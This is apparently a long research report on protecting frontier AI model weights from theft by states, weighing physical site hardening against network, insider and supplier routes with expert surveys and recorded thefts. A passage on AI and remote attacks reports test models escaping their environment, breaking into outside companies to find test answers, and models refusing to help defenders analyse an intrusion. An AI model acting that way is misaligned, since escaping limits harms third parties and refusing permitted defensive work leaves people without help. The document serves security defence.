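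Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign country is trying to take the weights secretly. Nevo and colleagues warn that defence will be much harder for a company based in a country whose intelligence service runs cyber or physical operations at home. This is presumably also true of a campus that a developer builds abroad, where the host government may control the police and influence local contractors.

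### Where the experts disagreed

The experts gave similar answers about conventional network attacks, but their answers varied widely on physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and especially side channels. They also agreed more about criminals and insiders than about states. The scores for states attempting physical attacks, which matter most to this dispute, are therefore among the least certain in the study.

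The variation is hard to interpret. The panel may have had little experience of physical attacks and been guessing. Or the government staff may have known of classified cases and given high scores while everyone else gave low ones, in which case a rough centre of opinion would understate the threat. The table gives only one number for each vector and attacker, so an outsider can't tell which happened. Many of the national security experts told the researchers that the great majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Those attacks could have been network intrusions as easily as hidden transmitters, so this doesn't support either view much.

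The experts agreed more closely about insiders, whom they generally considered a significant source of risk that deserves a large effort. Nevo and colleagues add that insider threats are part of many of the nine categories, not just human intelligence. This evidence is the study's best support for the sceptical view, but it covers the bribed drive technician as well as the engineer who copies files from his desk.

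The experts also disagreed about what would stop a state. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, and argued over details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, some thought that the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. On either view, a shielded building is not worth building. The case for expensive site hardening depends on a middle position, that the strongest states could defeat SL3 measures but stronger measures could seriously hinder them.

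The most controversial measures at those levels were the ones that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Fourteen of the 32 experts worked for companies that would have to bear that harm, which gave them a reason to resist, although they also knew best what such measures would disrupt. Experts disagreed over how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few tens at most, and others called that unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed over output-rate limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The disagreement over rate limits matters for physical protection because a rate limit gives inspectors months to find a planted device.

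Nevo and colleagues found that experts agreed more about which measures belong at each security level than about which of those measures contribute most. The experts' views therefore can't settle whether site hardening is the binding constraint. Their only two points of overwhelming agreement concerned non-physical measures: the importance of modern, well-run security infrastructure, and confidential computing as the next strategic step, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

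### Physical measures from SL1 to SL5

Each security level includes everything in the levels below it. The table lists the physical measures and protections against emissions that Nevo and colleagues add at each level in their overview.

| Level | Guarding and entry | People and devices inside | Emissions and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Whatever a cloud provider's data center has | None added | None added |
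| SL2 | Guards; only authorised people may enter | Restricted and logged visits; office security | None added |
| SL3 | Guards or locks at all times | Frequent sweeps for intruders; routine, meticulous sweeps for unauthorised devices | Penetration tests of entry controls and the facility |
| SL4 | More guarding, by people and digital systems | Meticulous logs of all access; no devices near the weights | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks; physical red-teaming |
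| SL5 | Much more guarding again | Supervision for everyone who enters; routine, rigorous device inspections; most communication disabled in hardware | Advanced measures against side channels, such as added noise; protection equivalent to that for the most sensitive classified information |

(In a penetration test or red-team exercise, a friendly team tries to break in.)

Most of the requirements added at higher levels govern people and devices already inside. SL2 requires a visitor log, SL3 a search for hidden devices, and SL5 constant supervision. Guarding also increases at every level, but the overview doesn't mention walls, fences or vestibules at any of them. The last requirement in the table, which points towards ICD 705, is the main one that covers construction. Read this way, the levels support the order that the attack-cost model suggested, in which searches and escorts come before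 walls.

A measure's security level mostly reflects how strong an attacker must be to make it necessary, not how much it helps. Nevo and colleagues generally placed a measure against a given vector at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. An SL5 measure is therefore needed only against the strongest attackers, and it might prevent many thefts or very few. They also adjusted the lists by judgement. For example, planting a device already scores 2 for an amateur, but sweeps for devices appear only at SL3. They doubted that any single measure could be relied on, and called for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

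### What the SL5 draft puts first

Thiergart and colleagues call physical security the foundation for everything else in SL5, but they chose what to include in their March 2026 draft by lead time. The draft covers measures that a developer has to plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware purchases and new organisational capabilities. They want a developer to be able to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to, and nobody can build a shielded facility in that time. Selecting by lead time leaves out quick measures and includes slow ones, regardless of how many thefts they would prevent. The inclusion of construction is therefore good evidence that it is slow, but not that it is what developers most need.

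The draft also describes when its authors expect a developer to want SL5. One main case is a company that is close to fully automating AI research and would earn more by using its best models internally than by selling access to them. Such a company could disconnect those models from the internet, which a company that depends on millions of paying users can't do. The models would then be air-gapped, and RAND's scores make physical routes look relatively attractive in that situation.

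Thiergart and colleagues highlight three open questions, none of them about buildings. The first is whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. The second is whether anyone can reliably detect training data or other inputs designed to attack the model. The third is whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites against a state. If it can't, sites would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted drives, which would replace a network risk with a physical one.

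Much of the value of the draft's expensive secure room depends on vetting staff, a problem its designers have not solved. The draft replaces government clearances with a private scheme, and only people in its highest tier may escort visitors. If private vetting can't detect an agent whom a foreign service has prepared for the job, he will get through the vestibule and his colleagues will trust him to watch over visitors. The rule that two authorised people must always be present helps, though less if the service has recruited both. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need classified contracts, shared government information or new laws to vet people properly.

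The physical questions are in an appendix, and some of them are large:

- which TEMPEST classification the hardened rooms should have
- how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that several such rooms share
- whether shielded racks need to meet the full National Security Agency specification or a reduced one
- whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, its own room or its own building
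- whether a company can meaningfully certify its own facility

The difference between a separate rack and a separate building could be a very large part of a project's cost. Even the cheapest option would require substantial construction, because the draft calls for the rest of the isolated network to be in hardened rooms in any case. But the draft doesn't settle how much extra construction the weights themselves require.

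Certification may be the hardest of the five. The draft lets the company's chief security officer or site security manager approve the facility, but leaves open whether this gives real assurance compared with government approval. An executive under pressure to open a data center has a reason to overlook a badly sealed cable duct, and an outside inspector might do more to fix that problem than a thicker wall would.

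How much of ICD 705 applies is also unsettled. According to Thiergart and colleagues, it depends on whether the developer wants to prevent only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. For example, the draft requires soundproofing to stop eavesdropping through the walls. Two terabytes of weights are too much data to steal by listening to conversations, though an eavesdropper might overhear a password or a detail about the system that would help with another step of the theft. The main benefit of soundproofing is probably that it protects what researchers say to each other.

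The Task Force's technical members worked in five groups, on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel, but none on physical security. This is possibly because the government has built secure rooms for decades and the Task Force could borrow its rules, whereas nobody has a ready-made standard for securing AI chips. Still, the draft's claim about the foundation comes from a process with no specialist group on physical security, much as RAND's physical scores come from a panel with no category for it.

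The two efforts are also not independent. Both acknowledge help from Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud. Dan Lahav, a co-author of the 2024 study by Nevo and colleagues, is chief executive of the security firm Irregular, and the draft's acknowledgments include two other people from Irregular. Both documents make clear that being thanked does not imply agreement. Still, where the draft and the 2024 study agree, it would be wrong to count them as two groups of experts who reached the same answer independently.

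### Measures for the next year

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) addresses a nearer goal and sets out 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND thinks a developer could phase them in within six to 12 months. It adapted the controls for model weights from SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Unlike a new shielded building, the physical measures in the 2024 outline of SL3 (guards, sweeps and break-in tests) would fit that timetable.

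SL3 is only meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, so meeting all 262 controls would not make a developer safe from a state. It would close some of the routes that states also use, particularly those through dishonest staff. The number of controls is a rough indication of the work involved, but it does not show which control prevents the most thefts. Nevo's proposal for a national effort to reach SL5 lists facility security alongside hardware, software and personnel security, but does not show which is furthest behind.

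The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models for a single owner. It finds that the standards work well in the settings they were written for, which did not include AI training.

Most of the gaps it identifies are digital. Chips in a training cluster exchange so much data that the usual ways of dividing a network and inspecting its traffic become less useful. An intruder could spread across the whole cluster through the management systems that control servers and update their built-in software. Developers buy specialised hardware from few vendors, so they have little bargaining power over its security. They also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so they can recover from a failure. These copies are portable,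 which makes them useful to a thief, and the standards don't protect them adequately.

Physical security and emissions come last on the list, but they become more important when the attacker is a sophisticated state. The Foundation's analysis finds that data center standards rarely call for adequate control of emissions outside classified settings. In the near term, it advises developers to start from NIST's strictest general set of controls, treat checkpoint storage as highly sensitive, isolate the management network and prepare for incidents such as weight theft. None of its near-term recommendations concerns buildings, guards or shielding.

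This gives the sceptic some support, but a gap analysis only identifies what standards leave out. Every serious data center already has guards and locked doors, and existing standards cover them, so they would not appear as a gap however important they were. The finding about emissions is more useful because the standards do have a gap there. But a survey of standards can't show whether a thief could recover whole model weights from emissions.

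### Research ideas and the people who know them

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the 2024 method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Of their 20 experts, ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten took part remotely at their own pace. The experts answered yes or no to whether each of 44 vectors was feasible for each class of attacker, and the researchers converted the answers to a five-point scale. A high score in this study therefore seems to reflect how many experts said yes, not the chance of success, and it isn't comparable with a score from 2024.

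The experts consistently gave human intelligence gathering the highest priority. An employee may give away an important idea in casual conversation, in a conference talk or on an overheard phone call. The experts also judged that even amateurs could exploit several vectors, including exposed passwords, social engineering and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

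This doesn't show that people, rather than buildings, are the weak point for weights too. A recruited researcher can explain a training method in conversation, but to steal the weights he needs a way to move terabytes of data past whatever monitoring, searches or rate limits the company has. The 2024 panel's agreement about insiders is better evidence about weights, though the panel expressed it less emphatically.

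Of the six vectors that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add for insights, three involve someone watching or listening: surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, and looking over a person's shoulder at a screen. Physical proximity matters for these, but often away from the developer's campus, because researchers also work at home, in shared offices, at conferences and while travelling. For the higher levels of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose isolated facilities with shielding against emissions, along with limits on researchers' travel and communication. A developer worried about ideas might therefore benefit more from shielding the rooms where its researchers talk than from shielding its server hall.

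The difference also affects what a state would choose to steal. Stolen weights give it a working model at once. A stolen training method is useful only if the state has the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can then improve one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that this may make some insights worth more than any single model. A state with plenty of chips might decide to use its spies for a few conversations with the right people rather than an operation against a data center, and better weight security would make that choice more attractive.

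## What recorded thefts show about network, supplier and insider routes

As of November 2026, no government, court or AI developer has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. Officials do expect attempts. In April, US senators warned AI companies in a letter that weights can be sent to China digitally and that losing them would be more like losing a finished product than a blueprint (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). Neither the senators nor the former officials described a known theft of weights.

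The evidence about routes therefore has to come from thefts of chip designs, classified documents, emails and less closely guarded models. These thefts show how people have got past real defences, and in most cases it is fairly clear whether stronger physical protection would have stopped them.

### Thefts and leaks at AI companies

The best-documented theft from an AI company is that by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer whose job gave him access to confidential information about the company's AI data centers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded more than 1,000 of them to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Converting the files helped him avoid immediate detection.

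Google had guards across its campus, cameras at most entrances, badge readers on the doors and on some floors, and escorts for guests. These measures didn't stop Ding, because he was allowed to be there and he sent the files out over the network. Google caught him only after he uploaded more files from China in December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google searched his earlier activity at the end of that month, 19 months after the first uploads, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup.

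Google's investigators also watched footage of the building's entrance and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China. A guard who compared faces with badges would have caught this, but Ding had taken most of the files long before. Google's security software raised an alert when an employee's badge and login appeared in different places, so the scans could have triggered one if Ding had logged in from China on any of those days.

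In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors had shown that he took more than two thousand pages about Google's chips, networking hardware and the software that runs its AI clusters, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. But in August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge let the trade-secret verdicts stand and sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, as MLex's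 *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported.

So the law currently treats the leading case of AI espionage as an employee's theft for his own business. Ding also stole documents rather than model weights. Two terabytes of weights would fill two million one-megabyte PDFs, which nobody could pass through a note-taking application. His success shows that walls don't stop an employee from uploading documents, but it is much weaker evidence about whether he could have uploaded a model.

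Model weights have leaked at least twice, both times from people to whom the developer had given a copy. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both companies found out because the leaks were public. Better physical protection at their own data centers would not have prevented either leak, since the copies were elsewhere. But neither company was guarding these models as a developer would guard its most valuable secret, so the leaks are better evidence of the danger of sharing copies than of the strength of developers' defences.

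The intrusion at OpenAI in early 2023 was a network theft that guards would not have stopped. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging and taken details about its technology from an employee forum, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. It is not known whether the hacker tried to reach them. OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and did not tell the FBI.

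### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

An alleged operation at OpenAI in 2026 is harder to classify. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026), prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined in July 2025, of plugging a home-made recorder into the back of a television in an executive conference room and hiding it with toilet paper. OpenAI found the recorder on September 30 and believes he planted it around September 28. A few days later, its security staff found a second recorder, along with his wallet and ID, in a bag he had left in the office.

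Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting conversations, not with working for a government, and he has not been tried. According to Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*, OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

If the allegations are true, this was an insider carrying out a physical attack, like the bribed technician in the earlier example. A stronger outer wall would not have kept out an employee, but prosecutors say he had no permission to enter that room, so a better lock on its door might have stopped him. OpenAI's staff found the device within two days. The case therefore supports controls inside the building, including searches for devices, and gives little support to the claim that physical protection in general is irrelevant. However, it happened in an office rather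 than a data center, and the likely target was plans rather than weights.

Developers seem to be drawing a similar lesson. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a Financial Times investigation that found OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". It also found that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for roles that watch its own staff, and that Meta keeps most employees out of the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. These measures control where employees go and what they do. They are evidence of what the companies worry about, but not that the worry is correct. The reporting may also miss new security measures in server halls, such as alarms, because a newspaper would find it easier to learn about office turnstiles.

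Anthropic also reported, in the filing for its share sale, which Constantin quotes, that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and that it expects this to continue. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company named pressure on existing employees as another threat. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the pressure on employees may be only a possibility. Anthropic says the false applications have already happened, but it did not say who was behind them, and some applicants may have wanted a salary rather than access to a model.

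A competitor can also copy some of what a model does without taking its weights, by training its own model on the first model's answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, who used over 3,500 accounts that it considered fraudulent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese AI firms in September, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported. The copy is usually imperfect, but a state that is content with one has less reason to attempt a difficult operation at a data center, and walls and searches do not prevent distillation.

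### People who carried secrets out of guarded sites

Governments offer a better test of strong physical protection because they have spent decades hardening rooms for classified work. Five Americans took large amounts of classified material out of such rooms between the 1990s and 2023.

| Person and workplace | What left, and how | How it came to light | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
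| Chelsea Manning, Army analyst in Iraq, 2010 | Hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents, on rewritable discs | Manning told an online acquaintance, who informed the authorities | Disabled disc drives; a ban on personal discs |
| Edward Snowden, National Security Agency (NSA) contractor in Hawaii, 2013 | A very large set of documents, by his own account on tiny memory cards | He gave them to journalists and then identified himself | Disabled ports; exceptionally thorough exit searches |
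| Harold Martin, NSA contractor, 1990s to 2016 | Paper and digital files, which he kept at home and in his car | Investigators reportedly came across him while looking into another leak | Routine bag searches at exits |
| Joshua Schulte, CIA software developer, 2016 | The agency's hacking tools, from an internal network | WikiLeaks published them the next year | Control of storage devices and administrator passwords |
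| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard, 2022–23 | Text he had typed out, then photographs of documents he had taken home | The documents spread from an online chat group | Printing controls; exit searches; supervisors who acted on warnings |

Ding sent his files out through his employer's internet connection. The five people in the table appear to have carried theirs out of the building by hand or, in Teixeira's case, partly in his memory, although prosecutors never fully showed how Schulte did it. The obvious explanation is that the classified networks they used had no ordinary connection to the public internet. They could use the internet only after getting the material outside, and several then did.

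This is the best public evidence of what happens when a defender closes the network route. Theft continued, as the weakest-link model predicts, but people with authorised access carried the data out instead. All five worked in places already approved for classified material. Thicker walls would not have stopped any of them, but searches and limits on storage devices might have stopped most.

Most of what these insiders took was much smaller than a frontier model. The roughly 250,000 diplomatic cables that Manning copied totaled less than two gigabytes, about a thousandth of the size of a two-terabyte model. Teixeira's method of printing out or photographing documents would not work for weights. Martin's case is comparable in scale. Prosecutors said they had seized at least 50 terabytes of digital data from him, though he had collected it over about two decades and they had not established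 how much of it was classified. A CIA task force estimated in 2017 that Schulte had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, so the agency could not tell whether it had lost the equivalent of a tenth of a two-terabyte model or 17 such models.

Storage has also shrunk since then. Snowden wrote in his memoir that he hid memory cards in a Rubik's Cube, his sock and his cheek. Cards of that size can now hold a two-terabyte model, and filling one at 100 megabytes a second would take between five and six hours. A card is far harder to find than Martin's boxes of paper. A guard who looks into bags would probably miss it, and a metal detector might too. Searches that catch stolen drives may therefore fail to stop theft by card unless the developer has also removed the ports that a card needs.

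The CIA task force blamed shared administrator passwords, weak control of removable media, and old data that users could access indefinitely. These are failures of computer management inside a very well-guarded building. They suggest that an organisation can feel protected by its physical security and neglect how its computers are managed, although a task force asked to explain a theft would naturally concentrate on whatever had failed.

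However, the table can't show that physical protection was a waste of money, because it lists only thefts that happened. If guards and shielding deterred foreign services from trying to break into the NSA, the table would still show plenty of insiders and no burglars. Further hardening of sites that already met government standards would probably not have stopped these five people, but an ordinary commercial data center starts with much less protection and might still benefit from the first few measures.

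### Suppliers and cloud logins

Russian intelligence used a supplier to reach thousands of organisations at once in 2020. Its hackers broke into SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and inserted hidden code into an update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers then selected targets from among them, which the White House later put at nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies. The tainted updates had been circulating for about nine months when the security firm FireEye, itself a victim, noticed that someone had registered an unfamiliar phone on an employee's account.

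Physical security at the customers' buildings was irrelevant to this attack because their own administrators installed the code. An air gap would have helped more. The hidden code needed instructions from a server on the internet, so it would probably have stayed inactive on an isolated network. Isolation also limits software supply-chain attacks against weights, because a malicious update can carry code into an isolated network but can't by itself carry terabytes out. A thief would still need someone to collect the data, or a device with a transmitter, which an agency might add to hardware in transit.

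The theft of a Microsoft signing key shows how a supplier's mistake can give attackers access to systems that the customer believes are secure. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a digital token that proves who they are, and a signing key makes the token valid. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen key to forge tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce Departments, without needing any employee's password. The State Department noticed the intrusion because its staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes and it paid for the detailed logs that the alert required.

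The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, found in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Better physical protection at the State Department would not have stopped the intrusion. It might have helped at Microsoft, but the key seems much more likely to have been stolen remotely. The Board considered the intrusion preventable and blamed a series of security failures, including Microsoft's use of a key issued in 2016 that it should have retired.

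Both operations took emails and documents rather than model weights. But a developer that rents its computers from a cloud provider also relies on that provider's keys, software updates and administrators. If anyone with a valid login can reach the developer's weights over the internet, a forged login may be enough to start copying them, and the guards outside the data center won't see it happen.

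### What breach statistics count

Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 12,195 confirmed breaches, mostly from the year to October 2024. In its breakdown by entry route, stolen or misused credentials account for 22%, software flaws for 20% and phishing for 16%. Suppliers or other third parties were involved in 30% of all breaches, twice the previous year's share. *M-Trends 2025* draws on 2024 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Where Mandiant could identify the first step, it was a software flaw in 33% of cases, stolen credentials in 16%, phishing in 14% and an insider in 5%.

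Neither company lists a break-in among the leading routes, which favours the sceptic. But the figures describe populations that differ a lot from a developer protecting its weights against a state:

- Verizon's breakdown by entry route leaves out breaches caused by mistakes or by employees misusing their access, so it can't show that outsiders are more dangerous than insiders.
- Mandiant counts organisations that hired it, usually because they already suspected an intrusion over their network. A company that found a strange device in a server room might have called the police instead.
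- Most breaches in both sets are the work of criminals, who want money quickly and have little reason to send someone to a building.
- Mandiant could not identify the first step in about a third of its cases.

Verizon counts espionage separately, at 17% of breaches. Spies first got in through a software flaw in 70% of those, a much higher share than for attackers in general. This is the most relevant figure in either report, and it is strong evidence for the network route. Verizon also says that espionage's share rose partly because different organisations had contributed data, so these percentages depend on who reports as well as on what attackers do.

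Nearly all the victims were also connected to the internet. A figure of 70% shows what spies do when a remote route is available, so it applies directly to a developer that serves its model to the public. It is almost no evidence about the routes to an isolated weight enclave, because hardly any of the victims had one.

### AI and the cost of remote attacks

AI has been making remote attacks easier, at least under test conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures this on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One represents a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from the first foothold to the theft of data. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), a paper by the Institute's researchers, reports that with the same computing allowance, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o,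 released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Giving a model ten times as much computing improved its results by up to 59%, so an attacker could get further by spending more on computing, without needing more skill. In April the Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

The range had no defenders working against the model, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A developer's real network should be harder to break into. The tests show that the routine work of moving through a poorly defended network no longer needs a team of experts, but they don't show that a model could steal from a well-defended AI company.

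Unplanned events in the summer of 2026 were less artificial. While being tested on their hacking skills, OpenAI's models used an unknown software flaw to escape from the test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to look for the answers, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that this took only hours. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations after a mistake gave them internet access during tests. None of these models was trying to steal secret weights, but they got into real companies without a human hacker directing each step.

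States have started using such tools deliberately. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic said AI had carried out or coordinated most of the malicious operations the company disrupted over eight months. One operation came from hackers whose methods resembled those of Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group behind the SolarWinds attack. They allegedly used AI to detect when security software had recognised their malware and to rewrite the malware until it was no longer caught. Anthropic's sample consists of people who were misusing Claude, so AI's large role in it is unsurprising and doesn't show how much of hacking in general relies on AI.

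AI also helps defenders. Hugging Face used its own AI models to detect OpenAI's intrusion. When it asked Anthropic's best models to help with the response, they refused because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face used a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai instead. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their software before anyone exploits them. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. Attackers need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to test and install every fix. But defenders can see their own code and start work before an attack.

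AI may make close-access operations easier too. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used AI tools to look up OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and executives' calendars, and that someone using his spouse's account asked a chatbot how to build and hide a recorder. OpenAI then used its own models to work out what the device was and where it had come from. AI probably helps less with these operations than with hacking, because a person still has to go to the conference room and risk arrest.

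In the attack-cost model, cheaper hacking lowers *n*, the cost of the network route. This strengthens the sceptical view for developers whose weights are on connected machines. It also gives them more reason to disconnect the weights, since that removes the route where AI helps an attacker most.

### How far the public record supports the sceptic

This section covers twelve cases: five at AI companies, five from classified sites and two through suppliers. None is known to have involved an outsider breaking into a building, but twelve cases are too few to settle how common break-ins are. Even if they were a fair sample of all thefts, break-ins could make up as much as 22% of the total and a sample of twelve would still contain none about one time in twenty.

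The recorded thefts are famous cases rather than a fair sample, and only the two supplier attacks are publicly attributed to states. Both were remote, as the sceptic would expect, but two cases can't show much about how states divide their efforts. People acting for themselves carried out most of the other thefts, using the access they already had because they had no agency behind them to try another route.

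The way cases become public also distorts the record. Manning, Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira came to light because they, or someone they gave the material to, made it available to others. A spy who passes the same files to a foreign government doesn't publicize the theft. The CIA task force acknowledged that the agency might never have learned of Schulte's theft if a state had taken the data and kept it secret. Prosecutions also make insiders look more important relative to remote attackers, because police can arrest an engineer in California much more easily than a hacker in Moscow.

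If thefts using planted devices become public less often than other thefts, the public record could greatly understate their share. Suppose states carry out 100 thefts from technology companies: 50 over networks, 30 through insiders and 20 with planted devices. If the public eventually hears about 20% of the network and insider thefts but only 2% of the device thefts, the record will contain about ten network thefts, six insider thefts and, most likely, no device thefts. Devices would account for a fifth of all the thefts but only about one-fortieth of the expected public cases.

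The record could also be distorted in the other direction, understating the network route, if many remote thefts go undetected. A cleaner or a guard can find a planted device, and OpenAI's staff allegedly found one in two days. A network intruder who copies a file leaves the original where it was. Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations as early as April 2026, and nobody noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic had found the intrusions because it started looking, and that nobody knew how widespread such hacking was. Nobody can correct the figures without knowing how often each kind of theft goes unnoticed.

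For the sceptic, the companies' connection to the internet is a more serious problem than missing cases, because better detection would not solve it. Even a complete record of thefts from connected companies would describe attackers who could choose the network. The classified sites are the only group here in which the network route was mostly closed, and there people carried the data out. A developer that plans to isolate its weights should therefore rely more on those five cases than on the thousands of breaches in Verizon's report.

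Even the classified cases leave out foreign services that use their own equipment and personnel. If a service hid a transmitter in a server hall and nobody found it, there would be no arrest, indictment or entry in a breach report. Much of what the public knows about such operations comes from leaked and declassified documents from the agencies that carried them out.

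## What intelligence agencies' close-access operations show

In one of the best-documented close-access operations, Soviet intelligence bugged typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. *Learning from the Enemy*, an official NSA history (Maneki, 2012), counts 16 machines fitted with hidden transmitters. The first reached Moscow in 1976, and the Americans discovered the operation only in 1984, in an investigation called Project GUNMAN.

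Each device sat inside a metal bar that ran the length of the typewriter. It sensed the movement of magnetised parts as the typist struck the keys, turned each character into a four-bit code, and sent the text by radio to a listening post nearby. The typewriters had no network connection, so nobody could have attacked them from a distance. Many of the NSA's specialists expected to find a bug in the encryption equipment, but the Soviets had bugged the typewriters, which handled messages before they were encrypted. The chips that run an AI model are a similar target, because they need the weights unencrypted.

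Maneki thinks Soviet intelligence most likely installed the devices while Soviet customs had the typewriters. A skilled technician would have needed about half an hour to install each one, and there was no sign that any American had helped. Marines guarded the embassy, but they had no reason to stop a delivery of office equipment. Higher walls would have made no difference, but radio shielding might have, since the devices had to get their signals out of the building. The case therefore supports radio shielding, which is expensive, but not other kinds of site hardening.

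American inspectors checked the embassy during those eight years and missed every bug. Much of their equipment dated from the 1950s and could not detect such short transmissions. The Soviets hid the signals among those of television stations and could switch the devices off remotely when inspectors were around. In 1978 a technician x-rayed typewriters, but only the parts that supplied power, and the devices of that period ran on batteries. The attack-cost example of monthly searches assumed that each search had an independent chance of success, but the searches in Moscow kept failing for the same reasons.

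The successful search was far larger. After an ally found a Soviet device in its own embassy, the NSA flew about 11 tons of equipment home from Moscow, and some 25 people took it apart and x-rayed it. One of them noticed an extra coil on a power switch, and later said he could easily have missed it. A rack of current AI servers can weigh more than a ton, so a search on that scale would cover roughly ten racks.

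Protecting equipment in transit is easier than searching it afterwards. The NSA x-rayed the replacement machines before shipping them so that it could compare them later, coated components so that tampering would show, and put microscopic marks on the staples and seals of the crates. As far as the NSA knew, the Soviets did not interfere with these machines, but it had also not known of any bugged typewriters before 1984. The Soviets took similar precautions for their own embassies, banning electric typewriters for classified work and sending manual ones abroad only in diplomatic pouches.

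Two other operations in Moscow planted bugs in things the Americans had accepted or ordered. In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador a carving of the Great Seal of the United States, which hung in his residence until 1952, when the State Department found a microphone inside. In 1979 the US began building a new embassy, partly with Soviet labour and materials, and eventually rejected the building because it contained so many bugs. A developer that pays for a hardened facility therefore has to know who is building it.

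### Equipment intercepted in transit

The US has used deliveries in the same way. The NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal newsletter article that Edward Snowden leaked, describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets. Staff opened the packages at a secret location, installed implants, and sent the equipment on. One target was Syria's state telecommunications company. Several months after the delivery, an implant connected to the NSA, which used it to explore the network.

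The article calls these interceptions some of the "most productive operations" of the NSA's hacking division, because they put access points inside networks that were otherwise hard to enter. In another case, described in a slide from the NSA (2013), analysts looking for a way into segregated networks found detailed plans for a classified telephone system and passed them to a team overseas that intercepted the shipment.

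Once the intercepted equipment was in place, the NSA's hackers could carry out the remaining steps remotely, according to a Der Spiegel report quoted by Common Dreams (2013). Interception is less useful against a weight enclave because an implant, like a tainted software update, can give an attacker access, but the attacker still has to extract terabytes of weights remotely.

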